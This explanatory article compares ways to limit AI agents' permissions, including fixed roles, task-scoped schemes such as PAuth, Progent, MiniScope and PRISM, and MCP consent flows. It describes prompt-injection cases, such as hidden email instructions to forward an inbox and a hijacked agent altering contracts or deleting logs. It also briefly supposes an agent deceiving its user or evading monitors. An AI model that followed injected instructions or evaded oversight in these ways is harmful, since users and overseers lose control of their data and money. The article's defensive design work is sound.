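Companies can set a card's limits more loosely than a task requires, partly because employees are accountable for how they use it. An employee told to buy a $100 chair knows she may not spend $499, even if the card would allow it. If she does, she may have to repay the money and could lose her job. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) argues that an agent with a user's full permissions lacks the user's discretion, awareness of context and accountability. Auth0 has an interest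 in this argument because it sells access-control software, but the point about accountability is sound. An agent can't repay the money, and the threat of being fired doesn't deter it. This is a reason to give an agent a tighter cap than an employee would get for the same job.

Auth0 describes a customer-support agent that should issue only small refunds. The company using the agent gives it general access to billing because the billing system offers nothing narrower. When a customer requests a full refund on a $10,000 order, the agent pays it. Auth0 recommends storing a $50 limit outside the agent and checking every refund against that limit. The agent could then pay a $5 refund on its own, but a request for $75 would go to a person for approval.

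The card model also depends on being able to undo some mistakes. A cardholder can often dispute a payment and may get the money back, but no similar process can recall data that an agent has disclosed.

Data is also harder to cap than spending. A $450 limit means the same thing at every merchant, but a ten-email limit is a poor measure of the possible harm, because one password-reset message could matter more than a thousand newsletters. Useful limits on data have to specify which information the agent can see and where it can send it. There is also no central checkpoint, like a card issuer, that every email, file and message an agent handles must pass through.

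### Who bears the loss

The specifications cover how to prevent an agent's mistakes in more detail than who pays for them. Under OpenAI's terms, which are the clearest on who pays, OpenAI is not the seller in purchases made through ChatGPT, and the merchant and its payment processor remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute). The terms don't determine whether the buyer will win a dispute.

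According to Visa's guide, payments confirmed with its passkey service are eligible for a liability shift. This generally means that the issuer, not the merchant, bears the cost of a fraudulent payment, because the cardholder has proved her identity. A liability shift doesn't settle what happens when the cardholder confirms her identity and her agent then buys the wrong thing.

AP2 and Mastercard leave that question open. AP2's mandates provide evidence for a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve one. PayPal, which plans to support AP2, says accountability falls on the user, the merchant or the issuer, not on the agent. Mastercard calls liability in disputes over agents' purchases ambiguous and also leaves dispute resolution out of its standard.

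US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a purchase counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Congress wrote that rule for people using someone else's card, and how it applies to an agent that misreads a request is unclear. If the traveller signs a mandate for any flight under $450 and the agent books the wrong day, the airline can use her signature as evidence that she authorised the purchase. If the mandate named the flight she wanted, it would support her case instead.

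## The case for giving each agent a fixed, narrow role

Much of the security industry wants each AI agent to have its own account, a role that people write and review, and credentials that expire within about an hour. The role would stay the same from one request to the next, just as a company sets the limits on an employee's card once and applies them to every purchase.

Governments and cloud providers now recommend most of this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. Microsoft tells companies in a July 2026 post on its security blog to treat every agent as a "first-class principal", meaning an account holder in its own right.

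The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet issued final guidance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. NIST's NCCoE, the centre behind the project, has since published a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

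### From registration to log

Suppose the traveller's employer wants one agent to book flights for all its staff. The employer first lists the agent in a registry, with a unique identifier, its purpose and the name of a person responsible for it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, so that other systems can verify which agent is calling, and refusing any agent or key missing from the registry. It also recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running, which could reveal a test agent that someone forgot to shut down.

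Giving each agent a separate identity replaces two common shortcuts that Fisher and Galluzzo criticise in NIST's *Back to the Future*. Some people share their own password with an agent, so the records can't show whether the person or the agent acted. Some developers give the agent a permanent API key, a string that lets any program holding it use a service, often without limiting what the program can do there.

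The company then gives the agent a role, which is a named set of permissions. Microsoft advises building roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of around teams. The flight agent's role might let it see when employees are free, search fares and pay airlines up to $1,500 per ticket, but not read email.

*AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends starting each role with no permissions and adding only those the work requires. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps what any role can allow the agent to do. If an administrator later mistakenly gives the role permission to delete records, a boundary that excludes deletion still blocks it.

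When the agent starts work, its software proves the agent's identity and receives a temporary token. AWS recommends a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. If the token leaks into a log file, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it, whereas a permanent key would work until someone noticed the leak and revoked the key. But a short lifetime doesn't narrow the role, because the agent's software can request another token with the same permissions when the first one expires.

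When an agent occasionally needs more access, Microsoft recommends keeping its identity and basic role unchanged and adding the extra permission only until that work is finished. For example, the flight agent could receive permission to cancel tickets during an airline strike and lose it afterwards.

Finally, the company's systems log every call. Microsoft wants each entry to include the agent, its role, the resource, the action, the time and the user who asked. For the Denver booking, the log would record that the flight agent paid an airline $420 on the traveller's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should not have permission to write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't delete the evidence.

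### Combining the user's permissions with the agent's

An agent that works for many people needs a rule about whose permissions apply. The easiest option is impersonation, in which the agent uses the user's token. In a May 2026 post, Red Hat, a software company, points out that anyone who takes over such an agent can access everything the user can. If the agent calls other agents, the records show only the user, so investigators can't tell which agent did what.

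Using only the agent's permissions makes it a confused deputy, because an employee could ask it for files she isn't allowed to open.

Red Hat avoids both problems by allowing only what the user and the agent are both permitted to do. If P(user) and P(agent) are their permissions, the agent's permissions while working for that user are:

P(user) ∩ P(agent)

In Red Hat's demonstration, Bob has access to finance and administration documents. On his own, he can open three of the five sample documents: a financial report, a set of administrative policies and a summary open to everyone. He then uses an agent with access to finance and engineering documents. Finance is the only department they share, so the agent can open the financial report and the public summary but not the administrative policies. It can't open the engineering document either, because Bob doesn't have access to it.

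The same rule applies when one agent calls another. Suppose Alice and the first agent she uses both have access to engineering and finance. If that agent asks for a review from a second agent with access to engineering and administration, the second agent can open only engineering and public documents. The second agent's token names Alice and both agents, so an investigator can see who asked whom.

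The rule limits access to what the user and agent are both allowed to access, which may still be more than the task needs. If Bob wants a summary of one financial report, the agent can still read every other finance document. The rule also would not have stopped the Copilot attack, and neither would any other check on the user's own permissions. Red Hat's system refuses any request without a user behind it, so an agent that runs on a schedule would need a different rule.

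### The advantages of a fixed role

Before running an agent with a fixed role, a company can work out what the agent could do. A reviewer can read the list of permissions and ask what damage a hijacked agent could do with each one. The role also stays the same from one run to the next, so if the agent is refused access, an engineer can reproduce the problem and find the rule responsible.

A fixed, narrow role limits what an agent can do even when the model fails to recognise a bad request. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, argues that a restriction is not a boundary if someone can talk their way past it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's devices. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and also "clean up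 the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. If its role had allowed only installing updates, the deletion would have failed, however innocent the request sounded.

Companies can also start now with the directories, roles and access logs they already use for employees and software. Fisher and Galluzzo argue in the NIST post that existing standards such as OAuth provide a starting point, although they will need to evolve. Companies don't have to wait for researchers to find a reliable way to predict what each request will need.

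Official and industry guidance combines fixed roles with some adjustment inside them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that fixed role checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions, especially if a system checks permissions only when the agent starts. It recommends checking every request and adjusting permissions for parts of a task. AWS and Microsoft also recommend temporary permissions.

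### The cost of covering every task

The main objection, from Parkinson and colleagues, is that an agent with a fixed role keeps the same permissions for every task, and these will often exceed what any one task needs.

Suppose an office agent handles ten tasks. Every task needs the same two permissions, such as looking up an employee and sending her a message, plus three of its own. A role that covers all ten tasks must contain 2 + (10 × 3) = 32 permissions, but the agent uses only 5 at a time. An attacker who hides an instruction in anything the agent reads could exploit the other 27. The role scores 27/32, or about 0.84, on Wei and Xiong's Over-grant Index. With n such tasks, the excess is 3(n − 1), so each new task adds three permissions that the other tasks don't need.

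Roles also tend to grow after the first review. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent only needs to find problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix them too, so it adds more write access than the work requires and never revisits the decision.

### What organisations actually grant

Studies of cloud accounts have found far more unused access than this arithmetic predicts. In risk assessments from more than 150 organisations, Microsoft (2021) found that over 90% of identities, which include the accounts of people and programs, used less than 5% of their permissions. The 1% figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from the 2023 edition of Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 209 million identities had used only 2% of the 51,000 permissions granted to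 them in 2023. It classed half of the 51,000 as high-risk.

None of these figures is specific to AI agents, and Microsoft sells software for managing permissions. An unused permission may also be needed in an emergency, but emergencies alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Microsoft's figures suggest that administrators also grant many permissions that no regular task uses. A review of unused access can find and remove these. But the office agent in the ten-task example would probably use all 32 of its permissions over a few months, so the review wouldn't remove the 27 that are excessive only for the task at hand.

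The 99.8% figure for GitHub mainly reflects a default setting. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 automated workflows, which do jobs such as testing or publishing code. GitHub gave every workflow permission to change the code unless its developer chose otherwise. Developers set permissions for only about 900 workflows (0.2%), and just 62% of those had the read-only access that the researchers recommended. Some of the other workflows may have needed to make changes, because the sample favoured repositories that workflows update. The study is therefore better evidence that developers rarely change a generous default than that 99.8% of workflows didn't need their access.

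Changing the default permissions is an easy remedy for new projects. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). The change applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on an October survey of 1,100 people who make IT and security decisions. Of these, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option.

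SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, only 33% had taken steps to ensure it. Respondents in both surveys were describing their own organisations. The results suggest that many companies haven't seriously tried narrow roles, but they don't show that narrow roles fail.

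Zorz quotes one explanation from Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, another security company. Nandakumara says it is hard to know in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful one. So companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

### Regular review and smaller agents

One reply from defenders of fixed roles is to review the roles regularly. AWS recommends a quarterly review and provides a tool that proposes a narrower role based on the permissions an agent has used. Microsoft also wants new approval whenever an agent's work changes significantly.

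Silverlock thinks quarterly reviews work better for people than for large numbers of short-lived agents. An agent that handles 200 requests a day would complete about 18,000 between reviews. He proposes using records of each run to suggest changes for a person to approve. The system suggests removing a permission that many successful runs never use, and may suggest adding one if tasks repeatedly fail for lack of it. But usage records can mislead, because an unused permission may exist for rare emergencies, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

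The second reply is to divide the work among several agents, which addresses the excess permissions that a review can't remove. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for different functions. The table shows the effect on the ten-task example.

| Number of agents | Tasks per agent | Permissions per agent | Unneeded on any one task | Total permissions to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
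| 1 | 10 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 12 | 34 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 50 |

In this example, splitting one agent into five removes 24 of the 27 unneeded permissions and adds only eight to the total that people must review. However, the company must manage more identities, each with its own keys and a person responsible for it.

The calculation applies only if the agents work separately. If a coordinating agent can direct all ten without further checks, it can in effect use all 32 permissions, even if its own role includes none of them. An attacker who misleads the coordinator with a hidden instruction could then use any of those permissions.

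The Australian Signals Directorate describes how trust between agents can make an attack worse. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The directorate recommends strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. Microsoft advises checking what an agent's permissions allow in combination, because several reasonable roles can together give it dangerous access.

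Splitting also requires the company to know the ten tasks in advance. This is realistic for a job like the nightly comparison of payment records that Silverlock describes, which reads the same kinds of data every time and posts a summary. It is much harder for a general assistant that might book a flight and then fix a spreadsheet.

Someone must also write the roles. The traveller's employer may have a security team to do this for its flight agent, but she has none when she books a holiday from home. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge in the NIST post that consumer agents are a greater challenge, partly because a business may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using her password. They conclude that consumers will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one.

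## The case for computing permissions from each task

A request such as "book me a morning flight to Denver for under $450" contains much of what a security team would specify in a role. Some researchers therefore want software to work out a new set of permissions from each request and withdraw them when the task ends. With these task-scoped permissions, companies would not have to list an agent's tasks in advance, and someone booking a holiday from home could limit an agent's access without a security team.

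*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises developers to scope permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity". It advises organisations that deploy agents to require new authorisation for anything outside that scope. It still recommends giving each agent a unique identity, so that investigators can trace its actions. The employer's flight agent would therefore appear under one name in the logs but hold different permissions for each booking. The Consensus describes least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing agents, although the principle does not yet have the force of law.

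That agreement on the goal doesn't settle how software should turn a sentence describing a task into a list of permissions. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

### What OAuth scopes leave out

Sharma and colleagues distinguish an operator, the tool an agent calls, from its operands, the values the agent passes to it. In "transfer $100 to Bob", the operator is the transfer and the operands are $100 and Bob. An OAuth scope normally covers only the operator. The bank can ask a user who wants to send Bob $100 whether the agent may make transfers, but if she agrees, the same token also lets the agent send $5,000 to a stranger.

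The frameworks that developers use to build agents often have the same gap. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common frameworks restrict which tools an agent can call, but by default don't check whether each call is authorised.

Defining narrower scopes doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many combinations to cover. A bank that wanted a separate scope for every combination of 50 payees and 1,000 whole-dollar amounts would need 50,000 scopes, and none would fit a payment of $12.50. Some values also aren't known when the user grants access. To "pay a quarter of my Citi balance," the agent first has to look up the balance at one company, then make the payment through another.

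An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for one specific payment instead of a general permission to pay. Sharma and colleagues object that someone still has to know the amount in advance, and that each call needs its own approval. Of the 100 tasks in their tests, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 at least five. The user would have to check intermediate figures that she never mentioned in her request. Sharma and colleagues expect people to give up and switch on automatic approval.

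### How PAuth works out the expected call

With PAuth, the user approves the wording of the task once, and each service checks the agent's calls against that wording, so no service has to trust the agent. Sharma and colleagues compare this to an escrow company handling a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector and the seller without asking her to authorise each step. The contract does not let the company send more of her money next month.

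Suppose a user tells her agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase bank account. She digitally signs the instruction so that the agent can't change it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks with a list of the tools each bank offers.

Chase uses its own language model to translate the request into a short program: look up the Citi balance, divide it by four and transfer the result to Citi. Chase never runs this program. Instead, ordinary software with no language model starts from the transfer and keeps only the steps that affect it. The result, which the researchers call a natural-language slice, describes the call that Chase should receive:

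transfer(from her Chase account, to her Citi account, Citi balance ÷ 4)

If she had also asked the agent to email her a confirmation, Chase's slice would leave out the email, because it doesn't affect the transfer. Citi derives its own slice, which covers only the balance lookup.

The slice contains a formula, so Chase needs a reliable figure for the balance, but the agent could report a false one. To prevent this, when the agent looks up the balance, Citi returns it in a signed envelope, a record that ties the value to the lookup that produced it. The agent can pass the envelope to Chase but can't forge Citi's signature.

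If the envelope contains $400, Chase divides by four and gets $100. A payment of $100 to Citi passes, but $101 to Citi or $100 to anyone else doesn't, although a $500 spending cap would allow both. When a call doesn't pass, Chase asks the user a precise question, such as whether she wants to transfer $101 to Citi.

Requests can also include conditions. If the user had said to pay only when the balance is over $1,000, the slice would include that test, and even the $100 payment would lead to a question. With a balance of $1,200, a $300 payment would pass.

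The same method works for longer chains. In one of the researchers' test tasks, a user asks to buy the cheapest item in a shop by bank transfer if it costs less than $80. Her request doesn't include the exact amount to pay. The bank accepts the payment only if signed envelopes show that the cheapest item was within budget, that the shop added it to the cart and that the cart's total equals the payment.

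### How PAuth performed

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench to test PAuth. (An unrelated benchmark has the same name.) They adapted most of it from AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks while attackers hide instructions in what the agents read. For each of AuthBench's 100 ordinary tasks, the researchers replayed the correct calls and then sent others that changed an amount or payee, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition.

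PAuth let all 100 tasks through without asking the user for approval. For all 634 adversarial calls, the service asked the user first, so someone who approves every request could still lose money. The results were the same on a second platform, where separate servers exchanged signed envelopes.

The researchers got the perfect score after rewriting the vaguer tasks. One original task was to invite a new colleague to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and add her to the "necessary channels". The new version gives her name, email address and the two channels. With the original wording, PAuth still blocked every adversarial call, but it let 71 of the 100 tasks through and prompted the user about the other 29.

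Asking about those 29 tasks was reasonable because their wording left out something the services needed. But people often write requests like the originals, so 71% is probably a better estimate than 100% of how often PAuth would let a task finish without interruption.

The researchers also designed all 634 calls to depart from the task. The test is good evidence that PAuth can detect such departures. It does not cover attacks that stay within the task, such as a seller listing a worthless item at the lowest price so that an agent told to buy the cheapest option picks it.

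### What PAuth assumes

PAuth relies on the user to review the text of every task carefully before she submits it. The agent can help by filling in missing details. If she asks it to email the third address in her contacts file, for example, it can look up the address, add it to the request and highlight it for her to confirm. But a misled agent could insert an attacker's address, and she would have to notice that it was wrong.

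Some requests need judgement that no formula can capture. PAuth marks the result of such a judgement with a placeholder that no actual value matches, so the service has to ask the user. An airline could check "the cheapest morning flight" against its list of fares and times, but it would have to ask about "the most convenient flight".

Every service also needs a language model that translates requests correctly. Sharma and colleagues tried four models, three of them on only part of the benchmark, and found no errors. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks by hand. Each service has to pay for its own translation, which cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

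The researchers argue that a mistranslation would usually block a correct call rather than allow a harmful one, because a wrong rule would allow an attack only if it happened to match the attacker's payee and amount. This is convincing for attacks, but less so for a misunderstanding that the agent and the service share. If the user says "my balance" to mean the amount on last month's statement, and both models take it to mean the current balance, the payment will go through for the wrong amount.

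PAuth also leaves some problems to the services. If the Citi balance changes between the lookup and the payment, the services have to decide which balance to use. They must also keep sessions separate, or an agent could replay a call that the user authorised in another session.

Checking a request also reduces the user's privacy, because Chase has to see the whole request. The bank might learn about a medical appointment that the user mentioned in the same sentence as a payment. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a service has to read a task to verify it.

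Finally, services must add PAuth to their systems. A company that can't wait could run its own checking software between the agent and ordinary OAuth services. That software would hold the OAuth tokens, so an attacker who took it over would get all the access those tokens allow.

### Progent: rules that can tighten but not widen unnoticed

Other designs put the check between the agent and its tools, so the services don't have to change. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent can call and with what values. Ordinary software checks each call and refuses any that no rule allows. The language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more.

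In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read email, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes limiting messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

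Progent handles these changes differently depending on whether they add permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow, the system applies the change automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The comparison is made by a solver, a program that can prove statements of this kind. Limiting messages to one account passes. Adding the Slack tools requires approval, and so would adding permission to forward email, even if the hidden instruction had caused the language model to propose it.

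On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while agents completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, a second benchmark, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every proposed expansion of permissions in both tests. Only 6% of the permission changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human reviewer would have had few to read.

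Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the first set of rules, which cut the success rate to 2.5% even with no later changes. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing scopes

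*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works with the OAuth scopes services already offer. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. A solver finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers them all, the user approves any scope she hasn't already granted, and software blocks calls outside those scopes.

As a simplified example, suppose a plan involves reading messages and writing a draft. An email service offers a reading scope that covers 8 tools, a drafting scope that covers 6 and a full scope that covers 30. If the solver minimizes the sum of the scopes' tool counts, it selects the reading and drafting scopes, which total 14, instead of the full scope.

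A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. One scope might allow reading mail and editing labels, while another allows reading mail and sending it. Either is enough to read a message, and neither contains the other, so the choice depends on how the designer scores editing labels and sending mail. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique.

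Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to choose the smallest permissions directly, commercial models scored 70% to 83% and open ones 20% to 34%, which supports using a solver for the calculation. MiniScope added 1% to 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

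However, MiniScope gives no protection within a scope. If a user approves sending mail so that the agent can invite a friend to dinner, the agent can then send any message to anyone. Sharma and colleagues find this weakness in OAuth, and choosing the best available scope doesn't remove it.

### Predicting permissions and learning roles

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares fixed roles with permissions chosen for each task. The experiment uses 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. A small language model predicts which of 15 permissions each request needs, and the agent receives only the predicted permissions that its department's role also allows.

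Noyan gives each of 15 permissions 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with granting all 15, the role alone removed an average of 8.65 points (27.9%), and the role and the prediction together removed 26.15 points (84.4%). This comparison is the clearest measurement of what a fixed role leaves exposed, but it also counts removing permissions that the task needs as an improvement. At the recommended setting, the model alone withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, and adding the role limit raised this to 23%, both above the 10% limit Noyan had set before the experiment.

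Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but it also granted more unneeded permissions. Neither model met both of Noyan's standards, for completed tasks and for accuracy, at any setting. A company could instead run the system in a mode that records excess permissions without blocking anything, but this would not prevent their misuse.

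Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, take a different approach and find out what a task needs by removing tools. They run an agent in a simulated environment, take away a tool and see whether the agent can still finish. The tool's necessity is the difference between two probabilities:

P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one example, an agent finds a failed software release in the logs and files a bug report. Removing the tool for reading stored files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the terminal, which lets the agent run any command, made no measurable difference. Agents with full access used the terminal in 31% of runs, but they could read the same logs another way. A review based on past use, like the one AWS recommends, might therefore have kept the terminal, even though it was dangerous and the agent didn't need it.

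PRISM uses 512 of these trial runs per benchmark to group similar tasks into about seven roles. A separate model assigns each new request to a role. When the model's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user decides whether to allow the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. PRISM therefore combines fixed roles with a choice made for each task.

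Across three benchmarks, PRISM cut the average number of tools per role from 45.7 to 9.9. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% with full access, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under AgentDojo's attacks, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of cases, down from 58.2%. Many of the remaining failures involved tasks that needed permission to make changes.

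Luo and colleagues report 20.5% for Progent in the same test. They wrote Progent's rules themselves, as templates for each type of task, so the comparison may understate how well Progent would do with automatically written rules. They also warn that PRISM's success rate would fall if users started asking for new kinds of tasks, and that real services are less predictable than simulated ones.

| Design | How it derives the limits | What it limits | Cost to tasks and users |
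|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Each service translates the request | Tools and exact values | Asked about 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording, none after rewriting |
| Progent | A language model writes rules and updates them | Tools and values | Tasks completed about as often; 6% of rule changes needed approval |
| MiniScope | A solver finds scopes for the agent's plan | OAuth scopes | Confirmation rate of 18% to 60% in simulated use |
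| Noyan's system | A small model predicts needs within a role | Whole permissions | 23% of tasks lost a needed permission |
| PRISM | Trial runs produce roles, and a model picks one | Whole tools | 78.2% of tasks completed, against 79.4%; asked in 6.8% of sessions |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Surapani and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They want researchers to report not only the share of attacks blocked but also wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users.

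### A credential that nobody issued

The best argument for task-scoped permissions is that their protection doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades detection. A monitor has to recognise a harmful action to stop it, and a more capable agent may find one that the monitor misses. If the agent has no credential for the company's bank account, the bank will refuse its payment whether the agent has been hijacked, has made a mistake or is deliberately deceiving its user.

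The component that chooses the permissions also doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, because it reads the user's request, which doesn't become harder to understand when the agent improves. The small model that Noyan trained in about fourteen minutes scored 0.881 on a combined measure of accuracy, compared with 0.886 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates an agent's bad decision from its effect. The researchers replayed requests that agents had made after exposure to an attack, changing only the credentials, so the agents' decisions were the same in every case. Broad credentials let through 1,649 requests outside the task's scope, while three kinds of scoped credentials let through none. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, agents completed few of their tasks, so the evidence is stronger for safety than for usefulness.

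The argument holds only if the agent can't get the credential elsewhere, such as from a token left in a tool. A capable agent might also find a flaw in the software that withholds the credential. And as with Hardy's compiler, the agent can still misuse a permission the task needs, unless the rules also limit how it uses that permission.

### Who checks the component that writes the policy?

If software writes the permissions, an attacker can target that software instead of the agent. If a rule mistakenly allows payments to anyone, no later check will catch the mistake, because those checks only enforce the rules.

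One defence is to write the policy before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. CapScope, the coding-agent system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), limits permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Helper agents can then receive only authority within that limit. PAuth also translates the request without access to outside data.

This protects the policy from hidden text, but it also means the policy can't reflect anything the agent learns. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarising one GitLab issue found that the issue depended on a second one. A ceiling written in advance would include the second issue only by luck or by being broader than the request required.

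The user's request may also be unsafe. Zhu and colleagues point out that a user may paste in text from a web page without noticing that it contains instructions. Noyan acknowledges that the small model will grant too many permissions if an attacker has altered the task description. The experiment did not test this, because all 600 requests were legitimate. Surapani and colleagues similarly criticize PAuth because a manipulated request could produce a broader slice than the user intended.

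A solver can't fully check the policy writer. Progent's solver proves that new rules are no broader than the old ones, but it doesn't check whether the old ones were right. If the first rules let the agent pay anyone, a change that limits it to a thousand payees passes the check. MiniScope's solver finds the smallest scopes for a plan, but the plan comes from the agent that the system is meant to restrain. If a misled agent plans to delete mail, the solver will find the narrowest scope that allows deletion, and the user has to spot the problem.

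People can limit the damage by setting an outer boundary that the policy writer cannot change. Noyan's system does this with the department's role. Progent lets companies and developers write permanent rules, and a rule written for a single task cannot allow anything the permanent rules forbid. The employer's flight agent could have a permanent limit of $1,500 per ticket and a limit of $450 for the Denver booking. If the language model misread the request and set the Denver limit to $4,500, the agent still could not spend more than $1,500 on the ticket.

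Within that boundary, the designs mostly leave doubtful cases to a person. Zhu and colleagues assume that the user makes sound decisions about permissions. Shi and colleagues tested a reviewer who read the initial rules and every expansion of them, and who refused unrestricted money transfers and unfamiliar recipients. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo was zero with that reviewer, compared with 1.0% when the system approved everything.

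## The case for asking the user when more access is needed

Progent and MiniScope ask the user when their software can't settle a question about access. Supporters of another approach would make the user's answer the main control. The agent would start with very little access and, when the task needs more, stop and ask the user, whose data and money are at stake.

The user often knows things that nobody could have written into the agent's role or worked out from her request. For example, if an agent is buying a flight and the airline unexpectedly emails the user a one-time code to confirm the purchase, the agent can ask whether it may read that one message.

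People also disagree about what to share, so a single rule wouldn't suit everyone. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people in the US what an imaginary assistant could share for them. Most gave the same answer about their music listening history but were almost evenly split over account credentials, driving licence numbers and passport documents.

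### How an agent asks for more

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its July 2026 version describes how an agent's software can start with few OAuth scopes and collect more. For a file-storage service, the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) would work like this:

1. The agent's software contacts the service without a token. The service refuses and names the scope it requires, such as "files:read".
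2. The user logs in and approves that scope, and the software receives a token.
3. Later, the agent tries to save a file. The service refuses again, this time naming "files:write".
4. The software requests a new token that covers both scopes, and the user approves or declines.
5. If she approves, the software repeats the call.

Most of these steps are recommendations, and authorisation itself is optional in MCP.

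The request in step 4 includes the old scopes so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. But nothing in the procedure removes a scope when the task that needed it ends. If S is the set of scopes requested so far and N is the set the service has just named, the next request is for:

S ∪ N

This set of permissions can grow but never shrink. The office agent in the ten-task example would hold five permissions during its first task. After one task of each kind, it would hold all 32, as it would under the fixed role. To avoid this, its software would have to discard the token after each task and start again with a small request.

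The first request can also be too broad. If the service doesn't name a scope in step 1, the software requests every scope on the service's published list. That list should contain only basic scopes, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing every available scope as a common mistake. It also recommends that a service name related scopes along with the missing one, so that the user sees fewer requests. An agent that needs to save one file might therefore ask to rename and delete files as well.

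Some products have not supported requests for more access after the first approval. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained that it offered no way to approve another scope during a session. The user had to log out completely and repeat the approval.

### Once, for a while or always

The user also has to decide how long her approval lasts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps: ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything. The last is available only for some individual apps or connections, not as a default for the whole account.

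When ChatGPT needs approval, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions. Some personal accounts also offer "Always allow". OpenAI says that actions such as sending messages, deleting files, making purchases and sharing sensitive information may need more review.

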